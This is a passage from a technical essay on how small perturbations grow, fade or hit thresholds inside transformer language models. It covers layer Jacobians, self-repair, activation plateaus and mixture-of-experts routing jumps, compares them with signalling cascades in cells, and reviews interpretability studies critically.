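The response coefficient of a cascade is the product of the coefficients of its steps. Engineers can use a similar product across a transformer's layers to calculate what happens to a small perturbation. But a step in a simple cascade passes on one number, the amount of active protein, while a transformer layer passes on thousands of numbers at every token position. The layer can enlarge a change in some combinations of these numbers and shrink a change in others.

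The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix that records this. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in output number i per unit of change in input number j. If δ₀ is the perturbation, written as a vector, and J₁ to J_L are the Jacobians of the layers it passes through, the perturbation comes out as

δ_L = J_L · … · J₂ · J₁ · δ₀

The formula is exact only for vanishingly small changes. Like response coefficients, Jacobians depend on the operating point, here the activations that a particular text produces, so a different text gives different matrices. They are easier to use than measurements on a cell in one respect, because a forward pass (one run through all the layers) has no retroactivity, so a layer's Jacobian doesn't depend on the layers after it.

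### Why the gains of layers don't simply multiply

Suppose a model has two layers and a residual stream with two dimensions. Each layer triples a change along one dimension and shrinks a change along the other to a fifth of its size.

| | Total gain, first direction | Total gain, second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers stretch the first direction | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Layer 1 stretches the first, layer 2 the second | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |

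In the aligned case, a change in the first direction becomes nine times as long. With the directions swapped between the layers, every change shrinks to 0.6 of its length. Each layer has the same gains in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from these gains alone whether the model amplifies changes. If the direction that layer 2 stretches is at 45 degrees to the one that layer 1 stretches, the largest total gain falls in between, at about 6.4.

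In a cascade where each protein activates only the next, the total gain is the product of the local gains, because each step passes on a single number. Transformers and branching protein networks need matrices instead, because their signals also have a direction. Multiplying the gains of a transformer's layers therefore gives only an upper limit on the total gain, and the true value may be far lower if the layers amplify different directions.

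### What attention, the MLP, normalization and the residual connection do

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, computed exact Jacobians for the separate parts of a layer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. They repeated this analysis on Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and got similar results.

The MLP block mostly stretches small changes. Its gain in the direction it stretches most is above 1 in every layer. Its squared gain, averaged over all directions, is also above 1 except in the first few layers, and rises towards the end of the model. Jaca and colleagues estimated this average quite well from just the overall size of the block's weights and how active its units were on the text. The estimate was least accurate in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens raised the average.

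A perturbation changes both the content that an attention block reads at the altered position and the weight that the block gives to each position. The effect of the changed content is a weighted average, so at any one position it can't exceed the largest change among the tokens read, unless the block's own matrices stretch it. The change in weights would vanish if each position put all its weight on a single token. Jaca and colleagues found that the weights were well spread out, with an entropy of 40 to 80 per cent of the maximum, so both effects were present.

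Measured over all positions together, the largest gain of attention is above 1 in every layer and grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. Jaca and colleagues attribute this growth to the way attention multiplies activations by one another. Plain copying could also produce it. If N later positions all attend to an altered token, each receives a copy of the change, and N equal copies at separate positions have a combined length √N times that of one copy. This copying is the transformer operation closest to a rod cell's recruitment of more molecules.

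*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) tracked how a change spreads from position to position. Garg and Beck damaged part of an input, then replaced the resulting activations, a few positions at a time, with those from an undamaged run. In the first layer of a ten-layer model with attention but no MLPs, a replacement at a damaged position moved the logit of the correct answer about 20 times as much as one at an intact position. Three or four layers later, replacements at intact positions had the larger effect, and by the last layers nearly all of the effect came from the position that predicts the next token. Ordinary pretrained models showed the same sequence. A change can therefore fade at the position where it entered while its effect grows elsewhere.

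Normalization counteracts growth. In the version that both of Jaca and colleagues' models use, its Jacobian is

J = (1/S) · (I − x·xᵀ / |x|²), with S = |x| / √D

where x is the stream, |x| its length, D the number of entries in it and I the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. The bracket removes the part of the change that points along the stream, since lengthening or shortening x doesn't affect the normalized vector. The factor 1/S shrinks whatever remains in proportion to the length of the stream.

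The residual connection adds the block's output to the stream that went in. Let b be the change in the block's output that the perturbation δ causes. The length of the new perturbation follows from

|δ + b|² = |δ|² + |b|² + 2 δ·b

Suppose δ has length 1 and b has length 0.5. Their sum has length 1.5 if b points the same way as δ, 1.12 if it is at right angles to δ, and 0.5 if it points the opposite way. Jaca and colleagues' abstract lists residual connections among the parts that promote stability, but this equation supports the weaker claim that the residual connection preserves a change, which shrinks only if a block adds something that opposes it.

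### Following one perturbation through the layers

The Jacobians describe each part separately. To see the combined effect, Jaca and colleagues made small changes to a single token's vector at the start of the model and measured the length of the difference after every layer. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. They interpret the late shrinking as a narrowing towards one next-token prediction.

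They also varied the size of the initial change, r. In the middle layers, the size of the resulting difference was proportional to r raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the initial change almost exactly doubled the difference. This exponent is a response coefficient with r as the input, and the steep steps of the frog oocyte's cascade have much higher ones. It does not measure the gain. The imaginary cascade that turned 10 molecules into 100,000 had a 10,000-fold gain, but its response coefficient was exactly 1.

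For very small r the proportionality broke down, because the difference never fell below a fixed floor. The model stored its activations as 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1. Jaca and colleagues give this spacing as the lower limit for a usable perturbation, yet the initial changes in their experiments on generated text were mostly 0.00035 or 0.0004. A change of that size may grow past the floor within a few layers, but rounding could still explain some of those experiments' results. Rounding matters less for the fitted exponent, which comes from the range above the floor.

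*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a different profile, in which shallow layers mostly damped a perturbation and deeper layers enlarged it. The evidence is an illustration with one input, "Cats are animals", that changed a single number in the stream by 0.01 or 1 per cent at one of four layers. This tests only one direction out of thousands, and a change made at layer 30 doesn't pass through the first 29 layers. The two profiles can both be correct, since they describe different kinds of change.

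### From random networks to trained ones

Physicists and computer scientists had a theory of this kind of growth long before anyone measured it in a language model. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, traces it back to work on random recurrent networks in 1988. In 2016, Ben Poole and colleagues analysed very wide networks with random weights and no residual connections. They found that each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs by the same factor,

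χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(h)²]

where σ_w² sets the variance of the weights, φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function, h is the number that enters it, and E stands for the average. Below χ = 1 the two inputs converge, which the theory calls order. Above 1 they separate exponentially, which it calls chaos. With χ = 1.1 the squared distance grows 117-fold over 50 layers; with χ = 0.9 it shrinks to about half a per cent. Half the logarithm of χ is the network's Lyapunov exponent, the average rate per layer at which two nearly identical states move apart.

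Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues used the theory to show that deep networks of this type are trainable only near the boundary between order and chaos, and engineers later used related methods to train a network with 10,000 layers. Residual connections make the boundary less sharp because they make differences grow as a power of depth instead of exponentially.

One number per layer is enough in this theory because random weights favour no direction, but trained weights do favour some. Farid measured the effect in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. For each copy, Farid estimated the largest gain of every layer and of the whole stack, using eight prompts of 16 tokens each. For single layers, Farid also divided out the lengthening of the stream. The result is the counterpart of a response coefficient. It gives the percentage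 change in the stream leaving the layer for each one per cent change in the stream entering it, in the most stretched direction.

| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Largest relative gain of a layer (geometric mean) | 2.1 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Largest gain of the whole stack | about 190 | about 800 to 1,200 | about 220 | about 1,050 |
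| Alignment | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The gains in the table are converted from the logarithms Farid reports. The alignment in the last row is the ratio of the logarithm of the whole stack's gain to the sum of the logarithms of the layers' gains, before any correction for the lengthening stream. It is 1 when the change each layer stretches most comes out in exactly the direction the next layer stretches most.

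Training made each layer about five times as sensitive, but the directions that successive layers stretch most became less aligned. In trained Pythia-160M, multiplying the layers' largest gains gives a figure in the tens of trillions, while the largest gain of the whole stack is about a thousand. The whole stack's gain also settled early, before 3 per cent of training in the smaller model, while the individual layers' gains were still rising at the end. These results come from only eight short prompts and two models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, that are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

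The poor alignment does appear in larger models. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. It compared the 64 directions in which the most stretched changes leave one layer with the 64 directions that the next layer stretches most. In Llama the overlap was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, the level expected by chance for two sets of 64 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo it was 0.032, twice the chance level.

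They also mention that Murdock Aubry and colleagues found such directions lining up in more than 30 models, and more so in models with better benchmark scores. Aubry and colleagues left the residual connection out of their Jacobians. When Fernando and Guitchounts did the same, the overlap in OLMo's middle layers rose to between 0.09 and 0.15, but Llama's hardly changed. The choice of Jacobian therefore explains at most part of the disagreement.

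A few directions account for most of the gain over a model's whole depth, even though neighbouring layers are only weakly aligned. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers and computed the effective rank, a measure of how many directions share most of the total gain. It was about 7 of 4,096 in Llama, 6 of 2,560 in Gemma and 42 of 4,096 in OLMo. In OLMo before training it was 326, so the concentration is mostly learned. If a change is in a random direction, only about 4 per cent of its length lies within a given set of seven directions out of 4,096. An engineer who tests a model with random perturbations could therefore conclude that it is stable and miss the few directions in which it is very sensitive. The rod cell is similarly selective, responding to one photon while thousands of stray transducins a second have almost no effect.

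These Jacobians describe a single token processed on its own, so they leave out the effects of attention between positions. The number of sensitive directions could be different in real text.

### How a change can grow and fade at once

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, seem to contradict Jaca and colleagues. They added steering vectors, each a direction that stands for a concept such as "origami" or "betrayal", to the activations of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, then compared the residual streams of the altered and unaltered runs layer by layer. The cosine similarity of the two streams, which is 1 when they point the same way, returned towards 1. The part of the difference along the added direction decayed, exponentially by their account. They concluded that the network actively weakens perturbations, and used this to explain why the model could report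 early injections better than late ones.

Neither measurement gives the length of the difference, which Jaca and colleagues tracked but Hahami and colleagues don't report. The invented numbers below show how widely results from the measures can differ for a single run, assuming the difference is at right angles to the stream.

| | At the injection | Many layers later |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 10 | 300 |
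| Length of the difference between the runs | 2 | 12 |
| Difference as a share of the stream | 20% | 4% |
| Cosine similarity of the two streams | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| Part of the difference along the injected direction | 2 | 0.5 |

The difference is now six times as long, but its share of the stream has fallen to a fifth and its projection on the injected direction has fallen to a quarter. Someone who measured only the last two rows would conclude that the model had recovered from the change.

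Trained models meet both conditions for such a result. First, their residual stream vectors get longer with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports exponential growth across several models, because each block adds to the stream and seldom cancels what is there. Its example is a rise from 9 to 942 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, but it places the second figure at layer 31 and that model has only 16 layers, so the numbers may come from a larger model. Second, layers turn changes into new directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found almost no overlap between the directions an early layer stretches most and the directions those changes have when they leave the layer. By layer 29 the overlap was about 0.7. A change injected near the start should therefore lose much of its projection on the original direction within a few layers, even if nothing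 weakens it.

If the stream in Jaca and colleagues' models lengthens as it does in other models, the difference they measured, which stays level through the middle layers, is a shrinking share of the stream. The two teams may well have seen the same behaviour, though they used different models and very different perturbations. One team made tiny random changes, and the other made large, meaningful ones. An experiment that reported the length, the share and the projection from the same runs would show whether they did see the same behaviour.

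The right measure depends on its use. The next block receives a normalized stream, so the share is the better guide to what that block will do. A lengthening stream also inflates the plain distance between two runs, even when later layers suppress the perturbation. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) uses cosine distance to avoid this inflation. It finds that changes tied to long-range patterns in the sequence lasted up to 6.8 layers before decaying, while the fastest-decaying changes lasted 1.3. The projection is useful for monitoring a fixed direction. None of the three measures gives the effect on the output, which depends on how the difference lines up with the directions that change the logits.

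*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured directly how a change to the residual stream affects the output. Guda divided the stream into groups of directions, starting from the direction that raises the logit of the token the model currently predicts. Group D holds the directions, a dozen at most, in which different prompts then differ most; group S holds the next such set; and group F holds the thousands that remain. In ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda altered one group once, an eighth of the way through the layers. Guda reports the effect on the next-token probabilities as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

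| Intervention | Average divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Rotate D at random | 0.052 |
| Halve F, keeping its direction | 0.047 |
| Scramble the direction of F, keeping its length | 2.8 |

Guda concludes that direction matters far more than magnitude. The comparison isn't quite fair, because scrambling a vector moves it about 2.8 times as far as halving it does. For small changes, divergence grows as the square of the distance, so distance alone could explain a factor of about 8 out of the 60. Guda also cites a study of Pythia models that matched the distances, and changes in direction still did much more damage. This is to be expected, because normalization removes changes in magnitude before each block.

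The rotation of D illustrates the problem of measures again. It turned that component about 102 degrees from its original direction, but by the second-to-last layer the deviation was below 2 degrees in all seven dense models (those that use all their weights for every token). In the other three models it was between 1.8 and 4.7 degrees, and on more varied prompts it reached about 30 degrees in one of them. Guda describes this as repair by later layers, but it could also be dilution. If the rotated component has length 10 and later layers add 300 in the original direction, the angle falls to 1.9 degrees even though the rotated part is still there.

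When Guda instead rotated a group of directions at every generation step, about 70 per cent of the way through the layers, later layers had less chance to compensate for the change. Rotating D changed the first token for 64 per cent of prompts, compared with 28 per cent for S and 23 per cent for the most variable part of F. Rotating D also often changed the kind of answer, for instance from a story to advice about writing, whereas rotating the other two mostly changed its content. Random groups of directions had less effect. Each group holds at most a few dozen directions, so repeatedly changing a small part of the stream can have a large effect.

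### Self-repair

Some later components offset a change. Researchers found this through ablation, which means removing a component's output or replacing it with an unrelated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss, which is an example of self-repair. They also found that late MLP blocks routinely lower the score of the most likely token.

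Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. A head's direct effect is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct token. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such repair for many later heads in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another.

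Part of it needs no compensating component at all. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution to the logit grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the one after it, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

With a logit of 15, a loss of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, this comes to 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 per cent difference in length is enough to produce nearly all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. They attribute another part to small sets of MLP neurons, which vary from prompt to prompt. These neurons normally counteract the output of earlier components, and they do so less when that output is removed.

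*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that most of what looks like a model repairing damage is opposition that was already present. On this account, a later head subtracts a fixed fraction g of an earlier head's contribution, so it subtracts less when that contribution shrinks, and nothing in the model has to detect damage. Any change in the earlier head's contribution therefore reaches the output multiplied by 1 − g. The paper examines a standard test in which a sentence mentions two people and repeats one of the names, and the model should continue with the other. All seven heads whose response followed the paper's rule also worked against the correct answer in the undamaged model.

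Such opposition is the best candidate so far for a counterpart to the rod's calcium feedback, but the two work differently. Calcium acts on an earlier reaction, and steady negative feedback of that kind reduces a response without reversing it. A later head can only add to the stream, and it overcorrects if g is above 1, which is consistent with the cases in which Rushing and Nanda saw ablation improve a prediction.

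*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) offers a way to separate the sources of repair. It ablates heads in GPT-2 XL on the same names test and compares the contribution lost with the actual fall in the score. The gap is the total repair, which the paper splits exactly into three parts: weaker opposition from heads known to suppress copied words, the net change in all other components, and the change in normalization. The split is exact whatever the mechanism, so it doesn't establish whether the second part is a real backup or more standing opposition.

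Linear predictions from products of Jacobians can become unreliable for large changes, as Garg and Beck found when studying how models recover from damaged inputs. They took the difference between the damaged and undamaged streams at the final position, added a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of it to the undamaged stream, and compared the resulting change in the logit with the linear prediction. At a quarter, the prediction was close whether or not the model had recovered and answered correctly. With the full difference, the error was four to eight times as large when the model had failed as when it had recovered. This gap widened as more of the difference was added. A difference in gain alone would have kept the gap constant, so the response must curve more sharply in the cases that fail.

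Training can change how a model responds to damaged input. When Garg and Beck trained their small attention-only model further on moderately damaged sequences, its response became closer to linear. They could then damage 90 per cent of the input before accuracy fell to half, up from 40 per cent.

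## Do trained networks have thresholds and saturation of their own?

Steep, saturating steps give the frog oocyte's cascade its threshold. Trained language models have thresholds too, although people who contrast cells with neural networks often assume that networks lack such steps, so that a small change in activations can keep growing without limit. Researchers can find these thresholds by gradually blending one prompt into another.

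### Blending one prompt into another

The experiment starts with two prompts that are identical except for their last token. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". After the first layer, the residual stream is the same for both prompts at every position except the last, where it is a vector A for one prompt and B for the other. The experimenter makes a series of blends,

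X = A + α · (B − A)

with α rising from 0 to 1, then runs the model on the first prompt, puts X in place of A, and lets the remaining layers work on it. The last step is to measure how far the output has moved from one prompt's output towards the other's. One measure is the relative distance

d = |x − x_A| / (|x − x_A| + |x − x_B|)

where x is the output for the blend and x_A and x_B are the outputs for the two prompts. If the layers responded in strict proportion, d would equal α and the graph would be a straight line.

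Janiak and colleagues used a slightly simpler measure, the distance from x_A alone. For prompts like the pair above, the output of a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, barely changed at first, jumped near the middle and then barely changed again. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues call the areas of activation space that produce them stable regions. Pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust" rising from a book, gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues infer that both activations lie in the same region.

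In a further test of 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jump was sharper in larger models. It also sharpened during training in the OLMo models, whose developers had saved copies along the way. Before training, the lines were almost straight, so the thresholds are learned. Hundreds or thousands of units in an MLP block switched between positive and negative along a path on which the output jumped only once, so the thresholds don't belong to single units.

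### A measure of steepness that suits blends

The Hill coefficient, which biologists use to describe the steepness of such a jump, depends on the ratio of two inputs, EC90 / EC10. Ratios make sense for a concentration, because zero means that no molecules are present, but in a blend α = 0 is just whichever prompt the experimenter called A. If the output goes from 10 to 90 per cent between α = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the coefficient is 11. With the prompts swapped, the same boundary runs from 0.7 to 0.8 and the coefficient is 33. Even a straight line gets a coefficient of 2, which would count as ultrasensitive in a cell.

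The difference between the two blends avoids this problem:

w = α90 − α10

This 10-to-90 per cent width is 0.8 for a straight line and close to zero for a sudden jump, and it stays the same when the prompts are swapped. Janiak and colleagues report the steepest slope instead, which sets a lower limit on the width. For example, a curve whose slope never exceeds 4 needs a width of at least 0.2 to rise by 0.8. Widths from different pairs are comparable only as fractions of the path, since some activations lie further apart than others. Multiplying w by the length of B − A gives the width as a distance.

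### How layers build a threshold

In 2025, researchers ran the blending experiment on the 36-layer GPT-2 Large to find out where the plateaus come from. They measured the activations after every layer, and each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and narrowed the boundary between them. The number of layers between the blend and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones. As in the smaller models, some prompt pairs gave a fairly straight line with no plateau.

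The researchers then froze one kind of block at a time by fixing its output at the average over all the blends. Freezing the attention blocks changed the curves only slightly, but freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without LayerNorm, its form of normalization, gave almost the same curves as the original. This makes normalization an unlikely cause but doesn't rule it out, because that version was an ordinary GPT-2 Large retrained without LayerNorm.

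It may seem odd that MLP blocks cause saturation, because their units have no ceiling. A typical unit gives almost nothing for negative inputs and rises roughly in proportion to positive ones. But two such units can produce a ceiling if one counts against the other:

f(x) = max(0, x − 0.4) − max(0, x − 0.6)

This function is zero up to x = 0.4, rises to 0.2 at x = 0.6 and stays there. An MLP block has thousands of units to combine in this way.

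A stack of layers can respond steeply even if no single layer does. Suppose each layer turns a blend fraction α into 3α² − 2α³, a gentle S-shaped curve with a slope of 1.5 at the middle. Applying several such layers in sequence gives the following values.

| Layers | Slope at the midpoint | 10-to-90 per cent width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.20 |
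| 6 | 11.4 | 0.09 |

The slopes multiply by the same chain rule that makes MAPK respond more steeply than MEK1. As in the kinase cascade, more steps steepen the response only if the steps have the right shape. The curve in this example is flat at both ends, so every layer moves a blend closer to whichever prompt it already resembles more. The blends in GPT-2 Large likewise started evenly spaced and soon gathered near the two prompts, leaving few near the boundary, where the MLP blocks were most sensitive.

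The comparison with the oocyte is limited because the state of the oocyte's bistable switch depends on its history. A forward pass runs each layer once and retains nothing from earlier blends, so the boundary is in the same place whichever way the experimenter crosses it. The boundary therefore resembles the steep but reversible response of the cell extracts more than that of the whole oocyte.

### The error-correction hypothesis

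A theory about how models store features prompted the search for plateaus. A model seems to represent many features, such as the language of a text or the gender of a person, as directions in activation space. It may have more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also produces a small signal along the directions of others. If a network computes with features stored this way, it needs some error correction to keep this interference from building up.

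In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) used this theory to predict that small changes to a real activation should have little effect, and that a change towards a feature should have an effect at a shorter length than a change in a random direction. A random change of length 1 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small has a component of only about 0.04 along any given feature, so it could stay below every feature's threshold, while a change of the same length along one feature might cross that feature's threshold. The rod cell filters out stray transducins in a similar way.

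The first prediction held in GPT-2 small. Turning a real activation in a random direction barely changed the model's next-token probabilities until the angle reached about 40 degrees, whereas turning artificial activations with the same mean and covariance changed the probabilities immediately. The second prediction also seemed to hold, but Heimersheim became less confident of it after later work with Daniel Lee suggested that the choice of comparison directions might explain much of the difference.

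A follow-up in the same model fits the theory less well. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split activations into a short list of active features. If plateaus came only from thresholds on separate features, any plausible combination of features should produce a plateau. The artificial activations had weaker plateaus than real ones, even when their features were as common and as closely related as those in real activations. Either the autoencoder's features aren't quite the model's own, or plateaus depend on which features occur together.

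Researchers have since found plateaus in larger models. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) examined six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. These included Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their results. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated an activation near the start of the model towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a set threshold.

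Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mainly tested whether a mixture of two features has to be larger than a single feature to have the same effect. If only the total size of a change matters, the mixture does not need to be larger. If each feature has its own independent threshold, an equal mixture must be 41 per cent larger, because it puts only 71 per cent of the change on each feature. They express the result as an exponent p, which is 2 in the first case and infinite in the second. For directions taken from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", the median p was 2.3, which corresponds to a mixture about 5 per cent larger. For random directions the median was 2.02, which corresponds to a mixture 0.3 per cent larger.

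The difference appeared in all six models, but 5 per cent is far below 41 per cent. The true figure may be higher, because the tested directions only approximate the models' features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 (12 to 15 per cent), and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately wrong. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could reflect a general robustness learned in training rather than error correction.

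Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, used a different method on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They drew a circle through two activations, passed every point on it through several middle layers, and measured how far the output moved per degree. The output moved slowly around each real activation, but between two real activations there was a barrier where it moved fast. Pairs of artificial activations with matching statistics usually had no barrier. The height of the barrier alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly.

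When Finlayson and colleagues used a single layer instead of several, the speeds for real and artificial activations did not differ noticeably. This agrees with the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large. They attribute the effect mainly to MLP blocks, which they isolated in some experiments by removing nearly all of the preceding text. Those experiments therefore show little about how attention might move a threshold in ordinary use.

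### How plateaus fit with a proportional response

Jaca and colleagues found that doubling a tiny perturbation almost exactly doubled its effect in the middle layers. This can be consistent with a plateau, because a proportional response can still have a low slope. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the stretch before the jump in GPT-2 small was "not flat, but linear", with a slope that varied from case to case. When they blended one real activation into another, the slope had changed by a tenth after 30 per cent of the path on average, and the response was steepest at 52 per cent. Tiny perturbations like those Jaca and colleagues used cover only the start of that path.

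*Transformer Field Theory* (2026) also reports a limited range in which small interventions have nearly proportional effects. Over most of the range, departures from a straight line stayed below 20 per cent, and the combined effect of two interventions was close to the sum of their separate effects.

A plateau can appear even if the layers don't shrink a perturbation. Suppose one part of the output grows steadily with α to a length of 1, and another part, at right angles to it, jumps from 0 to 9 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.3 the output is 0.3 from x_A and about 9.03 from x_B, so d is 0.03, whereas it would be 0.3 without the jump. The graph looks flat there although the steady part hasn't shrunk. A model could therefore have plateaus because later layers exaggerate the difference between prompts, without correcting anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues,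 2025) reports that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven open-source model families, but this may not be what causes the plateaus.

The choice of measure can also exaggerate a plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel plotted the Kullback-Leibler divergence between next-token probabilities, which grows as the square of a small change and so starts out flat in any smooth model. Giglemiani and colleagues obtained a step-like curve even when they made a steady change after the last layer, just before the model computed its logits. A flat divergence curve alone is therefore weak evidence of a plateau, though plateaus also appear in plain distances between activations.

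One result in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* is harder to reconcile with the experiments above. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the residual stream of LLaMA-2-7B and tracked the resulting difference between runs relative to the size of the stream. When the noise was 1 per cent of the stream and was added at a middle or late layer, the relative difference shrank through later layers. When the noise was 0.01 per cent, the relative difference grew wherever the noise was added. Both sizes are far too small to reach a plateau's edge in the earlier experiments, so both should have had the same gain.

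Jing and colleagues argue that the contrast arises because only larger changes engage the nonlinear parts of the network. Rounding could also explain it. The experiment used 16-bit numbers, and storing a number in that format typically changes it by about 0.02 per cent, which is more than the smaller perturbation. Each layer would then add new rounding differences, and the total difference would appear to grow. Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between the two behaviours rules out a numerical artefact, but rounding errors would also gradually become dominant as the noise got smaller. Repeating the experiment with 32-bit numbers would show which explanation is right.

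### Saturation in attention and normalization

Attention has a saturating step that closely resembles an enzyme's. An attention block gives each token a score z and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, the same formula that turns logits into probabilities. The weight on one token is

weight = X / (K + X)

where X = exp(z) for that token and K is the sum of the same quantity for all the others. This is the ordinary saturating curve, and the 81-fold rise in X that takes the weight from 10 to 90 per cent is a rise of 4.4 in the score. Near the top, the curve is almost flat. At a weight of 99 per cent, a small change in score has one twenty-fifth of the effect that it has at 50 per cent.

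Jaca and colleagues cite a proof that the change in softmax weights is at most half as long as the change in the scores. This source of saturation was mostly inactive in the model they studied because attention was well spread out. This fits the finding that GPT-2 Large kept its plateaus when its attention blocks were frozen.

Normalization puts a ceiling on strong changes. Suppose someone adds a vector of length c to a stream of length L, at right angles to it. After normalization, the component along the added vector is

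c / √(L² + c²)

of its maximum. It is 71 per cent when the two lengths are equal, 95 per cent when c is three times L, and 99.5 per cent when c is ten times L. The strength of an added vector has a natural zero, so the Hill coefficient does apply here, and it comes to 1.45. Finlayson and colleagues encountered this ceiling when they first tried straight paths. In models that normalize the stream before each block, very long activations made a group of layers add almost the same vector however much longer the activation became. The ceiling limits how strongly an added vector can affect the next block, but a small change of direction can still have a large effect.

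### Abrupt jumps in mixture-of-experts models

Some language models have a step more abrupt than anything in a cell. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts, and only the k with the highest scores process the token. Suppose k is 2 and the top three scores are 2.00, 1.50 and 1.49. A change that lowers the second score by 0.006 and raises the third by the same amount replaces one expert with another. At the tie, the output jumps by the difference between the two experts' outputs, multiplied by the weight that the router gives them. The jump stays the same size however small the perturbation that crosses the tie, so no Jacobian can describe it.

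How easily a small change switches the active experts depends on the margin between the scores of the last expert chosen and the first one left out. If every score changes by less than half this margin, the same experts stay active. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that the same error can therefore change one token's routing but not another's.

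Exact ties are infinitely rare, but *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that an input drifting at random will almost certainly reach one in finite time. The first tie it reaches will almost certainly involve one active and one inactive expert. Most of these models run several experts per token, so a single swap changes only part of one layer's output. The later layers then determine whether the swap affects the final text, as they do for any other perturbation.

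### What enzymes have and layers lack

Trained networks have thresholds and saturation, but we lack a convenient way to predict them. A biochemist can purify a kinase, measure its K_M and k_cat in a test tube, and use those constants to predict the reaction's rate at any substrate concentration. Inside a cell, binding to other proteins may make the prediction wrong, but the constants still describe that one step.

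An engineer knows every weight in an open model exactly, which is more than a biochemist knows about any cell. But nobody has found a few constants that summarize how a layer responds to every text. A layer's Jacobian changes with the input, and a plateau's width depends on the two prompts. Finlayson and colleagues' results also suggest that testing a layer alone may not reveal the barrier it helps create.

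Even within one model, sensitivity varies too much between directions for a single threshold to be useful. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but the response to the most sensitive direction was up to 70 times that to the least sensitive. Some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost immediately, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each pair of directions.

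## How does a hidden difference become a different text?

A model's activations and logits can change by tiny amounts, but its text changes only in whole tokens. At each step the software picks one token and appends it, so a perturbation either changes that token or leaves it the same. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the token with the highest logit. This makes the choice a sharper threshold than any activation plateau, because it switches at the point where the top two logits are equal, with no gradual transition.

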